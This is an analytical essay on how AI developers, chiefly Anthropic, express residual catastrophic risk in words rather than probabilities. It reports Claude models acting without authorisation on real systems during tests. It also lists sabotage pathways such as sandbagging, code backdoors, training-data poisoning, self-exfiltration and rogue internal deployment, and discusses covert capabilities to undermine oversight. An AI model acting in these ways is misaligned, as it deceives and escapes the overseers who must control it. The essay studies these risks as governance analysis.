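# Words or Numbers: How AI Developers State the Catastrophic Risk That Remains

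## What a statement of residual risk has to say

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the harm those models could do. They test whether a model could break into computer networks, work against the people who run it, or help someone make a biological weapon. They add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and then judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that is left. They almost always express it in words such as "low", or as a category that describes the model's abilities, and hardly ever as a probability.

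Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published an assessment of this kind in February 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) considers, among other dangers, sabotage, in which a model that an organisation relies on for important work could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report rates this risk as "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

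A reader learns from this that Anthropic is not alarmed and does not rule sabotage out, but little more. "Very low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and anyone deciding about insurance, regulation or emergency planning would treat those very differently. Anthropic also uses the words inconsistently within the document. It rates three of its four dangers "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them, and the fourth "low" with substantial uncertainty, but its summary calls all four "low". Outsiders can examine the reasoning, and METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with the verdict on sabotage, although it disputed several supporting claims and worried that the model may have realised it was being tested in some cases. But two parties can agree on a phrase while thinking of probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

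Anthropic's assessment is a risk report, a developer's published account of the catastrophic risk from its models and activities, taking safeguards into account. A system card accompanies a particular model and covers only that model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework behind its risk reports, requires the company to publish one every three to six months and to analyse the "leftover risk" after mitigations, another term for residual risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, distinguishes risk reports from system cards by this overall judgement of risk.

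### The parts of a complete statement

Suppose a fictional developer, Acme, publishes this sentence: "There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that our public models, with their current safeguards working, will enable a biological attack during 2027 that kills at least 10,000 people and that the attackers could not have carried out with other developers' models."

Acme has specified the event, the size of the harm, the period, the models and activities covered, the safeguards assumed, and whether the risk is marginal (what Acme adds to the risk that other developers' systems already pose) or absolute. Changing any one of these would change Acme's claim, even if the figure stayed at 1 in 10,000.

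| Item | Change to the sentence | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "a biological attack" becomes "an attack of any kind" | Stronger: the same figure now has to cover chemical and cyber attacks too |
| Size of harm | "10,000 people" becomes "1 million people" | Weaker: an attack that kills 500,000 no longer counts |
| Period | "during 2027" becomes "in the next ten years" | Stronger: spread evenly, it means about 1 in 100,000 a year |
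| Models and activities | "our public models" becomes "all our models" | Stronger: it takes in unreleased models, which may have fewer restrictions |
| Safeguards | "with their present safeguards working" becomes "whether or not the safeguards work" | Stronger: it covers any month in which a filter is down |
| Marginal or absolute | The clause about other developers' models gives way to "if every developer had models and practices like ours" | Stronger: it describes a whole industry that behaves like Acme |

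So a bare "1 in 10,000" can be read in ways that may differ by orders of magnitude, and a verdict in words that specifies all six items can be more informative.

Anthropic's sabotage verdict covers some of these points well. It names the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the report adds that the company's other models pose similar or less risk. The report also describes the safeguards in detail. For more than 90% of employees, for example, an automated supervisor checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the company's coding tool makes. Such details matter because a verdict may no longer hold if a safeguard it assumes fails. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic later raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a type of filter that screens for dangerous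 requests.

The event is less clearly defined. Anthropic analyses eight pathways, including hidden flaws in code and poisoned training data for later models, and each creates conditions for a later catastrophe rather than directly causing mass deaths. The chance of successful sabotage therefore differs from the chance of catastrophe, and the verdict concerns the chance of catastrophe.

Anthropic leaves open how large the harm must be and how soon it must occur. It says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves the specific thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 to other documents. For novel chemical and biological weapons it does give a comparison, but the comparison has changed. The February report is about damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the July version of Anthropic's policy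 counts anything comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which includes more events. The verdict describes what the company "currently" believes. The policy gives each report a coverage date, which determines the models and measures under review but not how long the harm has to appear. If a model poisoned training data in 2026, the damage might come years later.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic applies its sabotage verdict to both marginal and absolute risk, which can differ greatly. Suppose the yearly chance of a large AI-assisted attack is 1% with the models already on the market and 1.1% once Acme's model joins them. Acme's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. Absolute risk, as Anthropic uses the term, is the level the whole industry would impose if all developers had models and practices like Acme's. That might be 0.3% if Acme is more careful than its rivals, or 4% if it is less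 careful.

A developer's marginal risk shrinks as its competitors' models become more dangerous. If five equally dangerous models were on the market, withdrawing any one would change little, so each developer could truthfully report a tiny marginal risk while the total risk stayed large. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company commits to acknowledging when models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is limited. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is low, it must publish a comparison with competitors. If that argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

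### Forms a statement can take

Once the six items are in place, a developer still has to choose how to express the level of risk. The usual forms, each with an invented example, are:

- a word: "The risk is very low."
- a rank on a scale: "The risk is 2 on a scale from 1 to 5."
- a capability level: "The model has reached the High level in biology."
- a ratio: "The model raises the chance of a catastrophe by 50%."
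- a probability: "The chance is 1 in 10,000 a year."
- a range: "The chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year."
- a distribution: "The yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 of at least 100 deaths, 1 in 10,000 of at least 10,000 deaths, and 1 in a million of at least 10 million deaths."

A rank gives only an order, so a risk of 4 need not be twice a risk of 2. Words can also give an order, as in a later verdict from Anthropic, "Very low, but higher than for previous models", where the risk has risen but the adjective has not changed. A capability level describes what a model can do, so two models at the same level can leave very different residual risks if one has strong safeguards and the other has none. A ratio means little without its base, since a 50% increase on one in a million gives 1.5 in a million, while the same increase on one in a hundred gives 1.5 in a hundred. With a distribution,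 the developer does not have to choose a single threshold for the size of the harm, but has to make several estimates, when even one is hard.

European rules let developers state risk in words or numbers. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, promise to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk. They may use a word such as "moderate", a matrix such as "unlikely" by "high", percentage ranges set against ranges of damage in euros, or a probability distribution. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as a major advance on current company practice, with estimation that "quantifies" probability and severity, but a developer can meet the requirement without giving any numbers. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories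 normally have to use tiers defined by what the model can do, and they may add risk estimates. They also have to compare the risk with and without safeguards, which a capability level alone does not show.

### What a probability of catastrophe means

"Probability" can mean a long-run frequency, which is the share of cases in which something happens. A die shows six in about one throw out of six, for example, and an airline can count engine failures per million flight hours. "Probability" can also mean a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects something given their evidence. The figures in this field are probabilities in this second, less familiar sense. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 1 in 1,000 expects it about as strongly as drawing the one red ball from an urn of 1,000.

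Any probability given for an unprecedented catastrophe has to be a degree of belief, because the record is too short to estimate a frequency from. Suppose that three years have passed without an AI-caused catastrophe and that the yearly chance, *p*, was the same in each. The probability of three such years is (1 − *p*)³, which is about 5% when *p* is 63%. By the usual 5% standard, the record therefore rules out only yearly chances above 63%. Supporting a figure as low as 1 in 1,000 from the record alone would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

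A risk estimate can still draw on measured frequencies. A developer can count how often a filter misses a dangerous request in testing, but not how many capable people will try to misuse the model or how well its advice would work in a real laboratory. Anthropic gives similar reasons for its uncertainty about biological weapons: it does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and its tests are proxies for the real tasks. Because someone has to use judgement to estimate these unknowns, the final figure is also a judgement.

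A degree of belief also depends on who holds it. Anthropic writes that it does "not have consensus on a specific likelihood" that AI will automate research and upset the balance of power. It judged this risk "very low" for the models of early 2026 because of what those models could not yet do. A company that wanted to publish one figure would have to say whose it was, or how it had combined the figures of people who disagreed.

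### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over all possible harms. Anthropic gives this definition when it explains how it chooses which dangers to concentrate on, and says that it sometimes makes rough estimates and at other times reasons informally.

In an invented example with two dangers, an attack that kills 1,000 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, so its expected harm is 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 deaths a year. A pandemic that kills 10 million, within the range of 7 to 13 million excess deaths that Anthropic cites for COVID-19, has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, so its expected harm is 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 deaths a year. The pandemic is a thousand times less likely, but its expected harm is ten times as large. Someone who knew only that the attack was rated "low" and the pandemic "extremely low" would probably worry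 about the wrong one. The total also depends heavily on the pandemic estimate, rising from 110 deaths a year to 1,010 if the pandemic's chance is really 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more, and the same arithmetic explains this ratio. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and size *H*, its expected harm is *pH*. A 50% rise in *p* adds 0.5*pH*, so the sabotage carries about half the expected harm of the catastrophe. This comparison doesn't require knowing *p*, so it doesn't show how large either danger is.

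### The arguments over numbers

People who want numbers argue that a published figure gives outsiders something definite to hold a developer to. This would strengthen the outside scrutiny that Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues expected safety reporting in general to bring (*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024). They also want to compare developers, models and years, which is hard when one company's "low" may not mean the same as another's. And they point out that many small risks can add up to a large one, but that total can't be calculated from verbal ratings.

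Opponents of numerical estimates answer that a figure such as 1 in 10,000 suggests more precision than the evidence can support. They add that if a company puts a number on the chance of mass deaths, that number may be used against it in court. They also object that nobody can check an estimate for an event that has never happened, since a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

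## Anthropic's risk reports: from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models at least six times between October 2025 and August 2026. Every rating was some version of "very low" except the last, which was "low". Outsiders can follow how one company rated one risk over time, so the series is a good test of the claim that numbers would make developers easier to hold to account.

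### The verdicts in order

Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) only for models above a capability threshold that none had reached. For practice, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote one anyway about Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) described this evidence as strongly reassuring about harm that takes long, reliable and hidden work, and less reassuring about harm from a single action.

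Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that Anthropic had reduced the risk to a level fixed in advance. They claimed only to describe the risk as it stood, so from the start the verdicts had no set threshold to meet.

Anthropic published its next report, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explained that showing a model was below the capability threshold had become harder and more subjective than it liked, so it had promised a sabotage report for every new model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. The first company-wide report, also from February, repeated the sabotage verdict and added three others. In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Three days later, it amended the report to clarify, among other things,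 that staff had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system to look for weaknesses.

Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 gave the alignment risk as "very low" in the body but mistakenly as "low" in the summary. The company corrected the summary on 25 June, so it evidently treats these as different ratings. On 14 August it intentionally changed the model's rating to "low".

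The August report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. It deals mainly with Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat stronger model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. The table gives the verdicts in Anthropic's words. "Known" weapons are those Anthropic calls "non-novel".

| Risk category | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | October 2025 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
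| Sabotage | February 2026, both reports | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Sabotage | April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| Sabotage | June 2026 | "very low", corrected from "low" |
| Sabotage, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | August 2026 | "low" |
| Automated research | February 2026 | "Very low" |
| Automated research | August 2026 | "low", with less confidence |
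| Known chemical and biological weapons | February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | August 2026, looking back at February | "low" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | February 2026 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | August 2026 | "low", with substantial uncertainty |

The ratings for automated research seem inconsistent. According to rud.is, the rating "stays" at "low" in August, but Anthropic's February table has "Very low". The discrepancy may come from the February summary, which called all four risks low. Anthropic may also have changed the rating in between, since METR reviewed that section in May and expected the company to revise it. The drop in confidence is clearer, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's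 explanation that its most concrete tests no longer register increases in what its models can do.

Some of the risk categories also changed between February and August, so the ratings from those two months do not cover the same events. In February the sabotage category included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" as well as deliberate acts. By August it excluded honest mistakes, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, which makes it narrower. But Anthropic had also replaced "catastrophic" with "significantly harmful" in its description of later outcomes, which makes the category wider. For novel weapons, the threshold in Anthropic's policy used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant help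 but judges that they fall short of the new threshold.

### Why the sabotage rating rose

Anthropic attributes the rise to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these incidents, in which Claude models acted without authorisation on real computer systems during tests. The company disclosed the first on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another on 4 August. Both dates fall after the report's cut-off of 15 July, so Anthropic took later news into account when it set the rating.

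Anthropic raised the rating although it thinks its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web concludes that the company did so "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence", but that contrast is hard to maintain. The incidents were new evidence, and when a probability is a degree of belief, greater doubt about the argument for a tiny risk is a reason to believe that the risk is larger.

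Suppose an assessor thinks that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if her arguments are sound and 1 in 100 if they contain a serious mistake. If she is 99% sure that they are sound, her overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, which is about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If some incidents then reduce her confidence to 90%, her estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, which is about 0.0011, or roughly 1 in 900. Her estimate has risen more than fivefold, although the arguments themselves have not changed.

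Something like this probably happened at Anthropic, and thezvi, who disputes several of the company's claims, thinks the higher rating is right for this reason. He would call the risk "low" even if he believed nearly all of the arguments, because the model of the world behind them could be wrong. He also notes that Anthropic rates one component of the total, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not be rated "very low".

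Anthropic explains why the risk rose but not by how much, so the increase could be a factor of two or a factor of fifty. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model's review, which Anthropic published, described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A published range could have shown how far apart those people were, which the word "low" does not.

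### The eleven-month gap in the filters

The rating for known biological and chemical weapons changed for a different reason. Anthropic's models have had classifiers against such weapons since May 2025. The Next Web reports that for the first eleven months, the company did not apply them on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate them to produce training data. About 50,000 people had this access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

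The cause was a software setting meant for internal use only. It switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. The company thinks that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

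Anthropic then searched the old transcripts by running another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message the contractors had sent. This produced 1,197 high-risk flags, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards, and 62 from other conversations. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

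Anthropic later changed its February verdict from "very low" to "low". It now writes that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The safeguards it listed then included manual vetting of users exempt from the filters, but in practice tens of thousands of people it had not vetted were also exempt. Anthropic also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had another example from the same month, when it learned that contractors had used a stolen access key to reach several models, including Mythos Preview, without the biological filters.

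This is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a published verdict. Anthropic changed the rating because it found that it knew less about its own safeguards than it had thought, not because any event had made February more dangerous in retrospect.

### The figures Anthropic does give

Anthropic's policy page describes risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the many numbers in them mostly measure models, safeguards and incidents. On automated research, for example, thezvi reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Model 2 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. The corresponding threshold in Anthropic's policy is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic says that its own research has become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. A reader can see how close the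 company thinks it is to the threshold, but can't tell from this how likely a catastrophe would be on either side of it.

The only figure about catastrophe itself is a ratio, the "50%+ proportional increase" that Anthropic uses to identify sabotage that deserves attention.

Two reference cases from February better explain what "very low" rests on. If models could not reliably do complex technical tasks and people reviewed their work closely, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely". If models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do, it would consider sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, and staff were using Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily. This moves the company towards the second case, though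 it doesn't show how much oversight remains. A reader could have predicted the direction of the August change from the February text, but not its size.

Some of Anthropic's remarks suggest why it states risk in words rather than numbers. In 2024, when an earlier policy called for a safety margin between a model's tested abilities and a dangerous level, the company wrote that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" later. Those predictions concerned capabilities, which are easier to forecast than catastrophes. The February report calls novel weapons "an inherently uncertain threat model", and the company had no agreed likelihood to publish for automated research. Such uncertainty is a good reason to avoid a single figure such as 1 in 10,000, but a much weaker reason to avoid a range such as "between 1 in 100,000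 and 1 in 500", which would show readers how uncertain the company is.

### What METR could agree with

METR has reviewed Anthropic's verdicts since the first one. In 2025, both METR and Anthropic's internal review team agreed with the level of risk stated in the pilot report but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. METR took a similar view of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for the Opus 4.6 review it saw five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

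METR had much less access for the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the outcome as METR questioning the method and affirming that the risk is low.

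METR has accepted "very low" for some models and "low" for later ones, each time with objections to the reasoning. Its judgments may well be correct. But a reviewer can more easily reject part of the reasoning and still accept the conclusion when the conclusion is a phrase. Suppose a reviewer first estimates the risk at 1 in 5,000, then finds one of the developer's main arguments weak and raises her estimate to 1 in 1,000. She now thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely, but she can still agree that the risk is "very low". If the developer had published 1 in 5,000, she would have had to say that she disagreed, and by how much.

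A reviewer can still clearly criticize a report without numbers. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published two versions of its review, one of the text as received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR's finding was about the support for Anthropic's conclusion, which can be true even if the argument for it is poor. It is also hard to say how much evidence "very low" requires, since ample evidence that a risk is below 1 in 100 might be far too little to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. Anthropic hadn't said which it was claiming, so METR could judge the quality of the argument but not whether it was strong enough for the claim.

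GovAI explains that outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model above a very high bar of capability and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, has also been able to request an outside review, but thezvi and The Next Web note that it did not do so for the August report.

### Greenblatt's 2%

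Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has challenged Anthropic by arguing that no achievable path keeps aggregate existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) below 2%. If he is right, it is odd for a leading AI company to repeatedly describe risk as "low" or "very low" in its reports.

Anthropic could accept Greenblatt's 2% and still defend every verdict in the table, because his figure is a total, while Anthropic's sabotage verdict covers one danger from its current models. That verdict includes the ways those models might corrupt later ones, but not the risk from later models themselves. Suppose five developers each published a report every six months for ten years, and each report covered a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe. Many people would call the risk in each report "very low", but the risks in all hundred reports would add up to about 2%.

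His figure is most useful for asking what the verdicts are for. Anthropic defends its activities by saying that they "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do various beneficial things. Such a test needs some idea of the size of the risk. A benefit large enough to justify a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction may be far too small to justify a 1 in 50 chance, and a reader cannot tell from the word "low" which of these Anthropic has weighed.

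### Could anything have shown "very low" to be wrong?

Anthropic itself withdrew its "very low" risk verdict for known weapons, without any attack or sign of misuse. The main accountability argument for numbers, that a developer can keep a vague verdict whatever happens, is therefore too strong.

But the rating changed because a specific claim about which users the filters covered had turned out to be false, and the words "very low" had little to do with it. rud.is takes roughly this view. It calls the ratings the least interesting content of the August report and praises the accounts of incidents as "specific, falsifiable claims about a real system". The sabotage rating was tied even less closely to events. The February report did not specify what kind of incident would turn "very low" into "low". Some senior staff argued about the change after the incidents had happened, and the company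 thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating. If it had kept "very low", no outsider could have shown that this broke any commitment.

A number would not have been much easier to refute directly, because years without a catastrophe hardly help distinguish a small risk from a much larger one. A catastrophe would help distinguish them, because it is a hundred times more likely at a yearly risk of 1 in 100 than at 1 in 10,000. Someone who had thought the developer's 1 in 10,000 ten times as plausible as 1 in 100 would then think it only a tenth as plausible.

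A number would have made the revision easier to evaluate. If Anthropic had raised its estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 in August, readers could have asked why the incidents justified a fivefold increase rather than a fiftyfold one, and later checked whether the estimate fell once the company had repaired its test environments. The next report may well say "low" again, and readers won't know whether the risk has halved or doubled.

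Outsiders could see when numbers about lesser failures were wrong. If Anthropic had written in February that it was 98% sure that no large group of users had access to its strongest models without the biological filters, that statement would have looked bad by April. After a few more such statements, outsiders could have judged how far to trust the company's confidence. But someone would still have had to judge how much a missing filter adds to the chance of mass deaths.

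## Adding up many small risks: Anthropic's August 2026 formula

Anthropic used a formula to reach its August 2026 verdict on misalignment. It defined the risk as expected harm, broke it into parts and judged each part separately. But it judged them in words, and ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied. The formula is therefore a good test of the aggregation argument, which is that many small risks can add up to a large one and that verbal ratings hide the total.

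### The terms of the formula

Anthropic wants to estimate the total catastrophic harm, beyond what its safeguards prevent, to expect from misaligned computations in Mythos 5 and Model 2. According to the definition that thezvi quotes, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. A computation can meet this definition even if the output looks harmless.

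In plain letters, the formula starts with a sum:

*R* = *C* + *O* + *E*

- *R* is the total risk.
- *C*, the "covered" risk, comes from misalignment that nobody intended and that does harm through one of eight pathways on Anthropic's list.
- *O* comes from unintended misalignment that does harm in some other way.
- *E* comes from misalignment that a person or an AI model engineers on purpose, for example by planting bad training data.

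Anthropic does not break down *O* or *E*, but it splits *C* into three kinds of misalignment:

*C* = *K* + *W* + *D*

- *K* is the risk from known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists.
- *W* is the risk from unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it appears across a wide range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it.
- *D* is the risk from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context and appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

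"Severe" means that the misalignment could contribute to one of the eight pathways. Each of *K*, *W* and *D* is then a product, *p* × *h* × *u*:

- *p* is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs.
- *h* is the harm to expect if it does, before any safeguard acts.
- *u* is the unmitigated share, the fraction of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent.

The eight pathways are:

- diffuse sandbagging (deliberately poor work) on safety research
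- targeted undermining of safety research
- hidden backdoors in code that later misaligned models could use
- poisoned training data for later models
- self-exfiltration (a model copying itself to outside computers) and autonomous operation
- persistent rogue internal deployment
- undermining research at other large AI developers
- undermining decisions within major governments

Anthropic supports its ratings with numbered claims, and the table shows which claim goes with which factor.

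| Kind of misalignment | Probability (*p*) | Harm if it occurs (*h*) | Unmitigated share (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (*K*) | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive (*W*) | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent (*D*) | Low, for probability and harm together (Claim 4) | Rated together with probability | Low (Claim 5) |

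Anthropic concludes from these claims that *C* is "very low", but rates it "low" because the company is more uncertain after the summer's incidents. It also rates *O* and *E* "low".

thezvi calls the splitting and the factoring "accounting identities". They are true by definition, as it is true that a company's profit equals its income minus its costs, and he accepts them "if you could measure these things". He is right that an identity can't show that a risk is small. But this one does help readers to disagree precisely. A critic can name the factor that she thinks is wrong, and anyone can see that Anthropic did not rate the harm that pervasive misalignment would do.

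### What the words multiply to

Harm is an amount, so "low" harm needs a unit before anyone can multiply it. One could measure harm as a share of a reference catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Suppose that "low" means 1% to 10% for every factor. The product of three "low" factors is then between one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) and one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or between 10 and 10,000 expected deaths. Anthropic may well mean much smaller figures by "low", but the range would be just as wide, because each word that covers a tenfold range makes the product's range ten times wider.

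The same calculation can be applied to Anthropic's own ratings with an invented scale, where "high" means 50% to 100%, "somewhat low" means 10% to 30%, "low" means 1% to 10% and "very low" means 0.1% to 1%. The calculation assumes the full reference catastrophe for the missing rating.

| Term | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| *K* | 50% × 1% × 1% = 0.005% | 100% × 10% × 10% = 1% |
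| *W* | 0.1% × 100% × 10% = 0.01% | 1% × 100% × 30% = 0.3% |
| *D* | 1% × 1% = 0.01% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| *C* | 0.025% | 2.3% |

The covered risk could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 43 of the reference catastrophe, about a ninetyfold range. On the same scale, this range extends from below "very low" into "low". Anthropic's conclusion that *C* is "very low" is compatible with its ratings of the factors, but it does not follow from them.

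The terms Anthropic doesn't break down matter more than the ones it does. If *O* and *E* are both "low", together they add between 2% and 20%, which is far more than *C* at either end of its range. Their sum can even exceed the "low" band if both are near the top of it.

Each factor in the multiplication must also be conditional on the ones before it. The unmitigated share for *W* is the share of harm that safeguards would miss if a model already had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. thezvi rejects Anthropic's Claim 6 because he thinks Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated misalignment it failed to detect. In an invented example, safeguards normally let through 10% of harm and unnoticed misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring, which gives 0.1% when multiplied. But if safeguards let through 80% of the harm when misalignment goes unnoticed, the right answer is 0.8%.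 Anthropic partly allows for this, since it claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" if such misalignment exists and relies mainly on Claim 3, that the misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

It also matters whether *u* counts incidents or harm. If safeguards stop 99 small incidents that would each have done one unit of harm, but miss one large incident that does 1,000 units, they have failed in 1% of incidents but let through 1,000 of the 1,099 units, or 91% of the harm. The formula needs the share of harm, 91%. Anthropic's claims that harm is "likely to be mitigated" sound more like the share of incidents, 1%, so a reader could easily put the wrong figure into the formula.

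### Adding up the pathways

Anthropic's formula adds up the risk from each kind of misalignment rather than from each of the eight pathways, which avoids counting one misaligned model eight times. But Anthropic also argues separately about the risk from each pathway, and a reader who finds eight reassuring conclusions will want to know the combined risk.

Suppose each pathway has a 0.5% chance of leading to a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does depends on how they are related:

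- If the pathways are independent, the chance that none leads to a catastrophe is 0.995⁸, or about 96.1%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 3.9%.
- If they always occur together, the chance is 0.5%, because one bad year includes all eight.
- If no two can occur in the same year, the chance is 8 × 0.5% = 4%. This is the maximum, because any overlap means that the sum counts some years more than once.

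So if eight risks are each put at 0.5%, the total can still vary by a factor of eight. A reader told only that each risk is "very low" can't work out even this range.

Expected harm, by contrast, adds up the same way whether or not the events are independent, provided their damage doesn't overlap. If each of the eight pathways has a 0.5% chance a year of killing 10 million people, each has an expected harm of 50,000 deaths a year, and the total is 400,000. If they always occur together, a catastrophe is rarer but proportionally larger, with a 0.5% chance of 80 million deaths, and the expected harm is still 400,000.

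The total falls only if the pathways lead to the same damage, so that the second and third add no harm beyond the first. This is plausible for some of Anthropic's pathways, since a backdoor in code and poisoned training data could both lead to the same loss of control over AI. Because Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, its total depends more on this overlap in damage than on whether the pathways tend to occur together.

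### Claim 1 as a common cause

A common cause is one failure that makes several risks materialise together. The obvious candidate in Anthropic's argument is the failure of Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate models and limit what they do. thezvi points out that Anthropic admits in its report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Anthropic also names misjudging these capabilities as one of its concerns.

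Several of the other claims depend on Claim 1 because they rely on Anthropic having looked for severe misalignment and not found it. Anthropic concludes from this that there probably isn't any. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a search would be to detect severe misalignment if it existed.

An assessor might think, before any testing, that there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and her tests might never raise a false alarm. If the model has no covert capabilities, the tests detect misalignment 95% of the time, and a clean result lowers her estimate to about 0.6%. If it has strong covert capabilities, they detect misalignment only 20% of the time, and the same result lowers her estimate only to about 8%, which is about fifteen times as high.

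Now suppose that she is 99% sure of Claim 1. If it is true, each of the eight pathways has a 0.1% chance of leading to a catastrophe in a year, and if it is false, each has a 40% chance. The average for each pathway is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 40%, which is about 0.5%, as before. But because all eight pathways depend on Claim 1, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.8%, less than half the figure for independent pathways, while the chance of two or more in the same year rises from 0.07% to about 0.9%. Over half of the 1.8% comes from the 1% chance that Claim 1 is false.

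Her total also depends heavily on her confidence in Claim 1. If she is 95% sure instead of 99%, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 1.8% to 5.7%, although she has not changed her mind about any pathway. Readers of the August report would learn more from Anthropic's probability that Claim 1 is false than from a separate rating for each of the eight pathways.

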